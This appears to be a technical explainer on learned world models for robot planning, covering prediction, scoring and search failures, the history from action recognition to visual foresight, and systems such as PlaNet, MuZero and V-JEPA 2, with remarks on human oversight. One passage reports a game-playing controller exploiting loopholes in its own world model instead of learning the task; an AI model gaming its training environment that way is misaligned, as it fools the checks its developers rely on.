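# Learned world models for planning physical actions and what they imply for oversight

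## What is a learned world model?

A learned world model is a computer program that predicts how an environment will change if a machine takes a given action. Its designers train the program, usually a neural network, on recordings of earlier actions and their results instead of writing the environment's rules by hand. Robots use world models to choose movements, and developers of robots and self-driving cars use them to train and test control software. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, and researchers brought the phrase into work on neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

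The term "world model" is now used loosely. World Labs points out that it covers both a video generator that produces impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), found no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. Robotics uses the term more narrowly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a world model's predictions to support work such as control, planning or evaluation, so generating plausible future video is not enough. That work usually calls for *action-conditioned prediction*, which forecasts what follows if the machine takes a particular action. A program that has learned only that glasses on tables mostly stay upright can't help a robot arm predict what will happen if it pushes something into one.

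### The box and the glass

Suppose a robot arm must slide a box 60 cm across a table to a mark. The straight path takes 4 seconds but knocks over a glass, while a detour that avoids the glass takes 6 seconds.

The *state* is a complete description of this scene at one moment, including where the arm, the box and the glass are, how fast each is moving, and how slippery the table is. The robot has no direct access to the state, only to an *observation* from its sensors, such as a camera image in which the box may hide the glass. An *action* is a command for the next short interval, such as "move the gripper 1 cm to the left". A *policy* is a rule or network that maps observations directly to actions, so it could slide the box well without forecasting anything.

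A world model takes the present state and a possible action and returns a probability for each possible next state. In a notation close to that of Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the network. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. For one push, the model might give a probability of 0.9 that the box slides straight and 0.1 that it twists. The formula doesn't include a goal, and Chua and colleagues count this as an advantage because the same model can serve a new task in the same environment.

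Because systems cannot access the true state, many work with a *latent state*, a compressed list of numbers that a network computes from past observations and actions. People usually cannot interpret these numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that two situations can look equivalent for the task but differ in ways that matter for safety. If training focused on the box, the latent state may contain very little information about the glass. Other models predict images instead, which people can at least look at.

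One prediction covers a fraction of a second. To look further ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction. The resulting chain is a *rollout*, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, $H$:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1:t+H} \mid s_t, a_{t:t+H-1}) = \prod_{k=t}^{t+H-1} p_\theta(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

If the arm takes ten actions a second, the straight path is 40 steps long and the detour is 60. A horizon of 20 steps covers two seconds, so the forecast would not include a collision in the third second. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the ability to chain predictions as one of the properties that distinguish a world model from other predictive programs.

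The last term is *cost*, the number a planner is designed to minimize. It represents what the designers want. If the cost of reaching the mark is the time taken, the straight path has a cost of 4 and the detour has a cost of 6.

### Predicting, scoring and selecting

Choosing a path for the box involves three jobs: predicting where each path leads, scoring the predicted results, and coming up with the paths to try and picking one. The world model does only the predicting, though people often use the name for all three. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) states that a world model "does not, by itself, constitute a policy or controller".

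A failure of prediction, scoring or selection can end with the glass on the floor, but each leaves different evidence. If prediction failed, the forecast showed the box clearing the glass, which doesn't match what the camera recorded. If scoring failed, the forecast showed the glass falling, but the path still scored better than the detour, perhaps because the score counted only time. Such omissions are the usual cause of side effects, meaning harmful changes that the task did not require. If selection failed, the detour would have scored best, but the program only tried paths close to the straight one.

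*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tells such cases apart in simulation by using the planner's own cost to score a sequence of actions known to succeed. In PushT, a task in which a small pusher moves a T-shaped block into position, one planner failed on 34 of 96 test episodes. In 29 of those failures, the known solution scored better than every sequence the planner had tried, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it.

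On Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the same test gave the opposite result: the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. So Jia and colleagues computed the cost on both the scene the actions produced and the model's prediction of that scene, and measured how well each version separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cost reached 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions. In one episode, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. Jia and colleagues call these cases "scoring failures" because the score was wrong. This report counts them as prediction failures because the scoring rule was sound but was applied to a wrong prediction.

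A prediction failure also develops in a recognisable way over time. *CriticJEPA* (2026) followed a planner in a simulated maze as it revised a plan 90 times. The predicted error at the end of the plan kept falling throughout, but the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 within ten revisions, then stalled and ended at 23.4.

Better prediction does not fix the other two failures. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced a learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, so that every forecast was exact. Success at moving a block to a target rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 127 of the 139 episodes that still failed, none of the candidate plans the planner considered, either time it planned, would have succeeded. An exploratory experiment in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) isolated scoring by applying the cost function to real outcomes instead of predicted ones. On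 the cube task, the cost function was still uninformative, whichever model design supplied it.

To find out why the glass broke, an investigator can first score the detour with the planner's own cost function. If the detour scores better than the path taken, the search was at fault. If it doesn't, the investigator can run both paths in a simulator and score what actually happens. If the detour now scores better, the predictions were probably at fault, and otherwise the cost function probably was. Jia and colleagues caution that a selection failure does not guarantee that a longer search would succeed. Wang and colleagues note that a collision can also happen after all three jobs are done, for example when the motors respond late.

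### Three uses

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's predictions can affect what a machine does. In *planning*, the model runs while the machine operates. Before moving the box, the program uses the model to simulate several paths and compares their scores. It often carries out only the first part of the best plan, then observes the result and plans again, which is called model-predictive control.

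In *learning from imagination*, the model generates many imaginary slides across the table, and a training procedure uses them to adjust a policy. The finished policy can then run without the model. Any error the model introduced during training remains in the policy's behaviour, and there may no longer be a forecast to inspect.

In *evaluation*, the model stands in for the real world while another controller acts in it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) ran eight versions of a robot policy inside an adapted video generator and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated runs ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, though the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The videos also gave some idea of why a policy failed. For example, one policy moved the arm toward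 a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

A model that works well in one of these uses may not suit another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that a model that succeeds as a source of training data or as a practice environment may still not evaluate a policy reliably. Using the same model for both training and testing adds another risk. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the political scientist Amy Zegart describes a car that learns to drive in a simulated city and then takes its safety test in the same simulation. If the simulation makes wet roads less slippery than real ones, the car learns to drive too fast in rain and still passes the test.

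### Learned models and hand-written physics

Long before they had neural networks, engineers predicted how objects would move by writing down equations and measuring the quantities in them. Pushing an object across a table is a good case for comparing this method with learned models, because it has a standard set of equations and a large dataset of real robot pushes.

Kloss, Schaal and Bohg (2017), in *Combining learned and analytical models for predicting action effects from sensory data*, trained a neural network on about 190,000 pushes, all at 20 mm per second. On similar pushes, the network's error in predicting how far the object moved was 17.4% of the average movement, compared with 18.95% for an analytical model based on physics equations. On angles and contact points left out of training, the analytical model did better, with an error of 14.6% compared with the network's 16.5%. At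 higher speeds, the network's error in predicting rotation rose to more than 88% of the error from always predicting no movement.

The equations also got worse with speed, because they assume that the push is too gentle to accelerate the object. This assumption is documented and holds below about 50 mm per second. The box on the straight path averages 150 mm per second, so an engineer can tell in advance that these equations are the wrong ones for it. The network has no documented limits of this kind. Its limits depend on its training data, and finding them takes either good records of that data or tests.

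This does not make hand-written physics safer in general, because someone has to supply the shape of each object and the friction of each surface, which is hard in a cluttered kitchen. Learning can also require little data. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) trained a statistical model that outperformed the standard equations after about 100 samples and stopped improving before 1,000, roughly five minutes of pushing.

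### Chance and ignorance

Bauza and Rodriguez also repeated pushes that were identical within the precision of their sensors and motors, and the block ended up in different places. The spread their model learned was between 10% and 40% of the expected movement, depending on the push.

A forecast can therefore be uncertain because the outcome varies by chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model had too little data (epistemic uncertainty). In principle, Chua and colleagues distinguish the two by what should happen with unlimited data, when epistemic uncertainty should vanish and aleatoric uncertainty should remain. In practice, they train several networks, five in their experiments, on different resamplings of the same data. Where the networks disagree, the data were not enough to determine the answer. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that researchers typically take agreement as a sign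 that the model matches the real environment. This inference can be wrong, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake.

Whether variation counts as chance or ignorance also depends on how the state is defined. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) examined runs of 2,000 identical pushes on each of four surfaces. The block's path varied from push to push, seemingly at random. Much of this variation disappeared once the analysis accounted for the block's orientation on the table, because friction differed with direction. A model whose state omits orientation will treat the variation as chance, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

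The difference affects how someone watching the robot would respond. Suppose the forecast gives the glass a one in five chance of falling. If the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, the remedy is a wider path. If it comes from too little data, a few slow trial pushes with the glass out of the way might resolve it.

### What oversight means

Oversight is the ability of people, or systems acting for them, to see what a machine is about to do, judge it, and stop or correct it. In the box example, an operator would have to learn that the glass is in danger, decide whether that matters, and halt or redirect the arm, all before the first movement or within four seconds of it.

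A machine that predicts the results of its actions could be easier or harder to supervise. The obvious argument for easier is that the operator could review those predictions. A policy that turns camera images into motor commands gives the operator only the commands, whereas a planner with a world model may have predicted, before moving the arm, that a glass will fall. In principle, the system could show the operator that prediction and ask for approval.

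The argument that world models make oversight harder starts from the same forecast. The forecast can be wrong, as with the half-open door. It may exist only as a latent state, where Wang and colleagues note that information about hazards can be difficult to audit. A realistic video forecast can conceal physical errors. There are also many forecasts to check. The PushT planner that Jia and colleagues studied scores 9,000 candidate action sequences to produce a single plan.

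## How did recognising actions lead to predicting them?

Today's world models descend from two lines of research, one on programs that recognise human actions visually and the other on programs that learn to predict the effects of their own actions. The two lines used different data for decades, until robots began to plan with predicted video in the mid-2010s.

### Inferring plans and naming actions

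*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a program that was also a psychological theory of how people understand other people's actions. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes the experiments behind it. Subjects received a description of a series of actions and paused during it to say what the actor was trying to do. They usually gave a single guess, kept it vague when details were missing ("John is getting something to eat"), and replaced it when a later action contradicted it.

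BELIEVER imitated this by taking in descriptions of actions and fitting each action into a graph of an expected plan, in which the result of one action made the next possible. It then output the plan it attributed to the actor. When an action didn't fit, rules generated possible revisions to the plan, but Schmidt and colleagues never defined or implemented the procedure for choosing among them.

Henry Kautz and James Allen turned plan recognition into logical deduction in 1986. Their method required a hierarchy of all the plans a person might have, and it assumed the hierarchy was complete. In their cooking example, a program that learns someone is making marinara sauce can deduce that the dish is either spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. Unlike BELIEVER, it doesn't have to commit to one, but it also can't determine which is more likely. If the cook is making something outside the hierarchy,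 the deduction is wrong.

Neither program could see, so somebody had to supply the actions in symbols. Yamato, Ohya and Ishii (1992), in *Recognizing Human Action in Time-Sequential Images Using Hidden Markov Model*, started from camera images instead. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through unseen stages, such as the backswing and follow-through of a tennis stroke, each of which tends to produce certain visible signs. The system reduced each image to one symbol from a fixed set, so that a stroke became a string of symbols, $O$. Yamato and colleagues trained a separate model $\lambda_c$ for each type of stroke $c$, and the system chose the one that made the observed string most probable:

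$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c P(O \mid \lambda_c)$$

Yamato and colleagues' method recognised tennis strokes correctly more than 90% of the time, and training on more people improved its accuracy. The test was narrow, covering six strokes in what *Image Segmentation and Feature Extraction for Recognizing Strokes in Tennis Game Videos* calls a constrained environment. The method also has no option for "none of these", so it labels a player bending down to tie a shoe as making a stroke. The label describes a stroke that the camera has already recorded. Hidden Markov models can also estimate which symbols will come next, but Yamato and colleagues used theirs to classify.

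DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a far more ambitious project, Mind's Eye, in September 2010. Its systems had to describe what people did in videos of ordinary outdoor scenes, using verbs and short sentences. Communications of the ACM reported that DARPA hired 12 research teams, chose 48 verbs such as "approach" and "walk", and planned to spend about $31 million over the first three years. One of the four tasks, "gap-filling", required systems to "predict what will happen next", according to Airforce Technology.

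At least one team, at Colorado State University, did little work on prediction. According to its *Mind's Eye* page, the researchers concentrated on recognising verbs and describing events. In one sample video, their system correctly detects that a woman turns but misses the bowl of fruit she is carrying. In another, it reports that a man "arrives", which the researchers call debatable because he may just have stopped to meet someone.

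In *Seeing is Worse than Believing* (2014), Barbu, Barrett and colleagues measured how hard the task was. They had five people label the start and end of every action in part of the Mind's Eye video. Agreement between pairs of labellers ranged from 0.27 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when two labels had to overlap by only half to count as a match. Barbu and colleagues then kept the six verbs on which people agreed most, selected clear clips, and ran seven recognition programs on them. The programs were right 31% to 52% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

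Recognising actions was difficult partly because of the programs' limits and partly because the verbs were vague. More footage won't settle whether a man "arrived", for example. But if a program predicts where he will be in two seconds, the camera will record where he actually is, and nobody has to label anything. This made prediction attractive as a training task as well as a useful ability.

### From labels to forecasts

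Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, predicted the paths of pedestrians in surveillance video. Their program first marked which parts of the scene were pavement, grass, car, building and so on. It then learned from recorded walks how strongly people preferred or avoided each feature, and gave each possible path a probability:

$$P(s_1, \ldots, s_T) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta^\top f(s_t)\right)$$

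Here $s_t$ is the pedestrian's location at step $t$, $f(s_t)$ lists the features of that location, and $\theta$ holds the learned weights. A path through places people avoid gets a low probability. In one car park, the program predicted that people would keep to the sidewalk even though cutting diagonally across the tarmac was shorter.

Kitani and colleagues used 92 videos from two places to forecast pedestrians' paths. Given the start and end of a walk, their program assigned the pedestrian's actual steps a typical probability of about 20%, compared with 14% for a model that looked only one step ahead and 11% for a random walk. When the destination was unknown, the forecast was nearly as accurate as it would get after roughly the first third of the walk. The preferences learned in one place also carried over to the other.

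The program predicts a pedestrian's route by solving the pedestrian's own planning problem. It models how a step changes the pedestrian's position, scores locations by that person's apparent preferences, and works out which routes someone with those preferences would take. It includes only the pedestrian's actions and the effect of fixed surroundings, not other moving people, so it can't forecast how the pedestrian would react to an approaching robot.

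A year later, Koppula and Saxena (2013), in *Anticipating Human Activities using Object Affordances for Reactive Robotic Response*, had a robot act on forecasts. Their program predicted a person's next activity from their movements and the possible uses of nearby objects. If someone carried an object toward a refrigerator, the robot could open the door before they got there. For people the program had not seen in training, one of its top three predictions was correct 75.4% of the time at one second ahead, 69.2% at three seconds and 58.1% at ten. Errors could now have physical consequences, since a robot might swing a door into the path of someone who was only walking past.

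### Learning the effects of one's own actions

The second line starts with Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which described an organism carrying a small-scale model of the outside world and of its "own possible actions". With such a model, the organism could try out alternatives and react to a danger before it arose. BELIEVER had no comparable model of its own actions, because it took none whose effects it had to predict.

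Jürgen Schmidhuber implemented this idea with neural networks in a 1990 report, *Making the World Differentiable*. One network learned to predict what the machine would sense after an action, including signals that stood for pleasure and pain. A second network chose the actions. Because the predictions came from a neural network, Schmidhuber could calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted pain, and adjust the second network to reduce it.

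Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the same year, learned from both real and imagined experience. After each real step, the program updated its estimate of which actions were worthwhile and recorded what had followed. It then drew imagined steps from that record and learned from them as if they were real. In a small maze described in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the program needed about 25 trips to find a nearly optimal route without imagined steps, and three with 50 imagined steps for every real one.

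The textbook also describes an early failure. After the program had learned a route, the experimenters opened a shortcut, but the basic version of Dyna never found it. Its model still contained a wall at that spot, so every round of planning confirmed the old route.

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart used the term *forward model* for a network that predicts the outcome of an action. In *Forward Models* (1992), they used one to address a problem in teaching movement, where a teacher can show a learner where its hand should have ended up but not which joint commands would have put it there. Their learner first tried random commands and trained a forward model on the results, then used the model to translate each miss into a correction of the commands. The model could be fairly inaccurate as long as the learner measured the real miss instead of relying on the predicted one, because a rough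 model is often still good enough to find the direction of the correction.

David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach for images in *World Models* (2018). One network compressed each frame of a video game into a latent state, and another predicted the next latent state from the current one and the player's action. A very small controller learned to play using only these predictions. It was then tested in the real game, which was based on *Doom* and required the player to dodge fireballs. It survived for 1,092 time steps on average, well above the 750 that counted as solving the game.

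That result depended on making the model's predictions more random. With randomness set close to zero, the controller lasted 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play. It had learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing. More randomness made these loopholes less reliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge.

### Why watching is not enough

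A recogniser, or a forecaster such as Kitani's, learns which events usually follow others. A planner must predict what would follow if it chose the action itself, which can differ from what usually follows that action in the recordings, even when they are accurate and plentiful.

In the earlier example of the box and the glass, a robot might learn from 100 recordings of people pushing the box. In 75 of them there is no glass on the table, and everyone takes the straight path. In the other 25 there is a glass that the people can see, but the box hides it from the robot's camera. Twenty of these people take the detour, and two of them still knock the glass over. The other five carelessly take the straight path and break the glass.

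| Path | Breakages in the recordings | Expected breakages if the robot always takes this path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 of 80 (6%) | 25% |
| Detour | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2.5% |

In the recordings, the straight path looks both faster and safer. It looks safe because people mostly chose it when there was nothing to hit. A robot that picks it every time will also pick it when the glass is there, and will break the glass in a quarter of its attempts. The statistician's notation for this difference, due to Judea Pearl, writes $do(a)$ for an action that someone imposes regardless of circumstances:

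$$P(\text{break} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{g} P(\text{break} \mid a, g)\, P(g)$$

Here $g$ indicates whether the glass is present. The ordinary conditional probability, $P(\text{break} \mid a)$, weights the two cases by how often people chose path $a$ in each, which produces the misleading 6%.

Adding the pushers' commands to the recordings doesn't solve the problem, because the 6% prediction was already conditioned on the action. It helps either to record whatever influenced people's choices, here the glass, or to let the robot choose its actions at random, so that its choices have no connection with hidden circumstances. Jordan and Rumelhart's random commands therefore amounted to an experiment as well as a source of data. But a robot acting at random on this table would break some glasses.

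Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine demonstrated a related failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained programs to copy expert video game players, and in some versions the screen also displayed the expert's previous action. The programs played worse with this extra information. Experts often repeat an action, so their previous action was a good predictor of their next one, but a program that relies on its own previous action will keep repeating its mistakes.

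### Planning with predicted video

Video prediction brought the two lines of research together. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Ian Goodfellow and Levine published a network that predicted the next frames of a video by estimating how the pixels in the current frame would move. They trained one version on videos of people moving about, with no information about actions, and another on videos of robot arms pushing objects, together with the commands sent to the arms. The version trained with commands could predict how a scene would change under different commands, while the other could only predict how the scene would continue.

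Finn and Levine used the second kind in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2017). They trained it on about 50,000 pushes that their robots had made without supervision. To set a task, a person marked a point on an object in the camera image and the place where it should go. The program then sampled many short sequences of commands, predicted where each would move the marked point, and sampled again near the best ones. It controlled the arm by model-predictive control, making a new plan after each new image. The robot could push objects that were absent from the training data, but only over short distances.

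The system had no label for "push", and nobody had told it the shape or weight of any object. It learned from raw video, as the Colorado State team had wanted to do, but its training data also included the robot's commands. Newer systems such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) combine the older abilities in a single pretrained video model, which recognises and anticipates actions and, once extended with robot data, can also plan them.

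### When a prediction becomes a movement

For supervisors, the main change was in what happens after an error. James Donlon, who ran Mind's Eye, expected people to respond to a smart camera's alerts and dismiss the false ones. If the camera flagged a man as assembling a package in a public square, an operator could replay the clip and see that he was a city worker putting up a sign. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in Communications of the ACM that false alarms could harm people as much as accurate ones. Still, people could review a label before acting on it, because the camera took no action itself.

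In visual foresight, the program compares its predictions and the arm moves without a person approving the choice. The next camera image may show that a prediction was wrong, but only after the arm has acted on it. The program can plan again if a block has slid too far, but that won't repair a broken glass. To prevent such damage, a person or another program has to catch the error before the arm moves.

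## How does a robot plan by searching a learned model?

Finn and Levine's visual foresight system planned with model-predictive control and a search for a good sequence of actions. Both procedures are still common, and the search often uses an algorithm called the cross-entropy method.

### Model-predictive control

A robot under model-predictive control repeats four steps:

1. It converts the latest camera image into a state, usually a latent state.
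2. It searches for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. It carries out the first action and discards the rest.
4. It takes a new image and returns to the first step.

If $c$ is the cost of a single step, the search looks for

$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} c(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the outcomes the model predicts. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, write the same problem in terms of rewards, which a planner maximizes instead of minimizing. They point out that the answer is the best plan only within the horizon. A detour around a glass begins by moving the box away from its target, so a planner with a short horizon may count the cost of the detour but not its benefit.

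### The cross-entropy method

A robot can't try every sequence of actions, because there are infinitely many. The cross-entropy method samples some of them and gradually concentrates on the better ones:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a bell curve, which has a mean and a spread for each action.
2. Predict the result of each sequence with the model.
3. Score each predicted result.
4. Keep the $K$ best sequences.
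5. Move the bell curve to fit those sequences, then draw again.

The fifth step is usually

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(a^{(i)} - \mu\right)^2$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is one of the sequences kept, $\mu$ is the new mean and $\sigma$ the new spread. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the mean as its plan.

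Suppose a robot must move a box 60 cm with one push, and its model predicts that the box will move 0.8 times as far as the push. The program samples five pushes per round and keeps the best two.

| Round | Quantity (cm) | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | Predicted movement | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| 1 | Predicted miss | 28 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
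| 2 | Push | 55 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | Predicted movement | 44 | 52 | 60 | 64 | 72 |
| 2 | Predicted miss | 16 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

In the first round, the best pushes are 60 and 80, so the mean becomes 70 and the spread becomes 10. In the second, the best are 75 and 80, so the mean becomes 77.5 and the spread 2.5. If the search stopped there, it would return a push with a predicted miss of 2 cm, even though it had already sampled one with a predicted miss of zero. Some planners therefore also store the best sequence they have tried.

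The search finds the best push according to the model, which may be wrong. If the box really moves only 0.7 times as far as the push, a 75 cm push leaves it 7.5 cm short. The next camera image shows the gap, and the robot plans another push of about 9.4 cm, which leaves the box less than 1 cm short. As with Jordan and Rumelhart's forward model, rough predictions can be good enough if the robot measures its actual errors.

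*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) used the method at a much larger scale in a system called PlaNet. For each decision, PlaNet ran ten rounds. In each round it evaluated 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and kept the best 100, for a total of 120,000 one-step predictions per decision. A version without the repeated rounds, which took the best of 1,000 random sequences, did worse on all six test tasks.

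Hafner and colleagues also varied the planner's settings while using a simulator's true dynamics, so that every prediction was correct. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, a horizon of 6 steps gave poor results and about 8 was best. Much longer horizons made performance worse because there were more possible sequences to search. With a learned model, errors also tend to grow as a rollout gets longer.

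A bell curve has only one centre, which can be a problem when there is more than one good route. If a box can pass a glass on the left or the right, the best sequences may include some of each, and their average goes straight through the glass. Further sampling usually settles on one side, but it may be the worse one.

The method remains in use. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), published in September, applies it with a cost that depends only on the end of the plan:

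$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{z}_H$ is the latent state that the model predicts after the last action, and $z_g$ is the latent state computed from a picture of the goal. The cost depends only on these two states, so what happens along the way matters only if it changes the final state. A path that passes 1 mm from the glass can score as well as one that stays well clear.

### What the model keeps

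Whether a latent state contains information about the glass depends largely on what the training requires the model to predict.

PlaNet learns to redraw the camera image from the latent state and to predict rewards. The planner saves time by not generating images, but people can use the network that redraws them to see what the model predicts. For the running cheetah, the redrawn images stayed accurate for 50 steps. Hafner and colleagues also trained small networks that recovered most of the simulator's positions and velocities from the latent state. On most tasks, PlaNet performed about as well after 1,000 practice episodes as D4PG, a method without a world model, did after 100,000.

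*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program whose model doesn't have to reconstruct its observations. MuZero trains its latent state to support three predictions: the immediate reward, the total reward to expect later (the *value*), and the moves a search would be most likely to select. The latent state doesn't need to match the real state of the game. Because these games have a limited list of moves, MuZero can use a tree search, which extends the most promising sequences one move at a time.

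MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although, unlike AlphaZero, it was not given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model for 10 seconds per move worked as well as searching with a perfect model, even though training had used searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and MuZero played well even when it followed its network's preferred move with almost no search.

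*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model generally could not predict the value of ways of playing that differed much from those in its training data. The network's preferred moves helped by keeping the search where the model was more accurate.

TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to continuous movements. Hansen and colleagues trained it to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value, but not images. It addresses the problem of a short horizon by adding a predicted value at the end of each rollout:

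$$\sum_{h=t}^{t+H-1} \gamma^{h} R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^{t+H} Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

$R$ is the predicted reward for one step, $Q$ is the predicted total reward from the end of the rollout onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The planner samples sequences much as the cross-entropy method does, but it gives better sequences more weight in the average. It starts from its previous plan and takes some candidates from a learned policy.

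TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods overall across 104 simulated tasks using the same settings throughout, and one 317-million-parameter version learned 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest methods of its kind in the mid-2020s, but lists reliability in real use as an open problem.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the latent state that its own encoder, the network that compresses images, will compute from a later image. It does not need rewards or have to reconstruct images. Training must prevent *collapse*, a useless solution in which the encoder makes every prediction correct by giving every image the same latent state. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presented a JEPA that learns directly from images with only two terms in its training objective. The model has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster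 than models built on large pretrained networks.

| System | What it learns to predict | How it scores a plan | Can it redraw the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Images and rewards | Predicted rewards | Yes |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and favoured moves | Predicted rewards and value | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Latent states, rewards and values | Predicted rewards and value | No |
| LeWorldModel | Latent states | Distance from a goal image | Only with an extra network |

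If the reward for moving the box depends only on its distance from the mark, training like MuZero's doesn't favor including the glass in the latent state, unless the glass affects how the box moves. PlaNet's training does, because the glass appears in the image the model learns to reconstruct, although a small or transparent object may have little effect on the image error. A JEPA falls between the two because its training doesn't discard the glass for being irrelevant to a reward, but doesn't require the model to keep every visible object either.

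Checking what information a model has kept is hard because few systems let users query the model. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that presented world models. Only six offered a way to look up the state of particular objects, or physical quantities such as friction, while the model was running.

### V-JEPA 2 and real robot arms

The JEPA approach has been most fully tested on physical robots by Meta's researchers.

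*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained in two stages. In the first, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of robot commands. The program hid parts of each video and learned to predict their latent states.

With a small classifier on top, the same encoder correctly classified 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling objects. On Epic-Kitchens-100, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, the task is to predict an action one second before it starts. The right action was among the system's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

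In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each video came with a record of the gripper's position, angle and opening, from which they calculated the robot's actions. They included both successful and failed attempts, without labelling which was which. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

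A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find actions predicted to lead to a latent state close to the photograph's. The robot then carries out one action, which can move the gripper by at most about 13 cm, and the planner plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy they trained further on the same robot dataset to imitate recorded actions. The table shows average success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

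| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, small differences may be due to chance. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing each object than at grasping it, although picking something up includes a grasp. Its advantage over Octo on most of the object tasks is much larger than these differences.

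The team also compared planning in latent states with planning in video. For the video planner, they adapted Nvidia's video generator Cosmos to predict the effects of robot actions. On the same graphics card, choosing an action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though the search with Cosmos covered only a tenth as many candidates. In the laboratory where they compared the two, the robot using Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials but never managed to pick up and place an object.

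Planning with video can still work well in the narrower role of improving a policy's choices. *IRASim* (2025) used a video world model this way on Push-T, raising the overlap between the T-shaped block and its target from 0.637 to 0.961, where 1 is perfect. World action models avoid a separate search by generating video and actions together.

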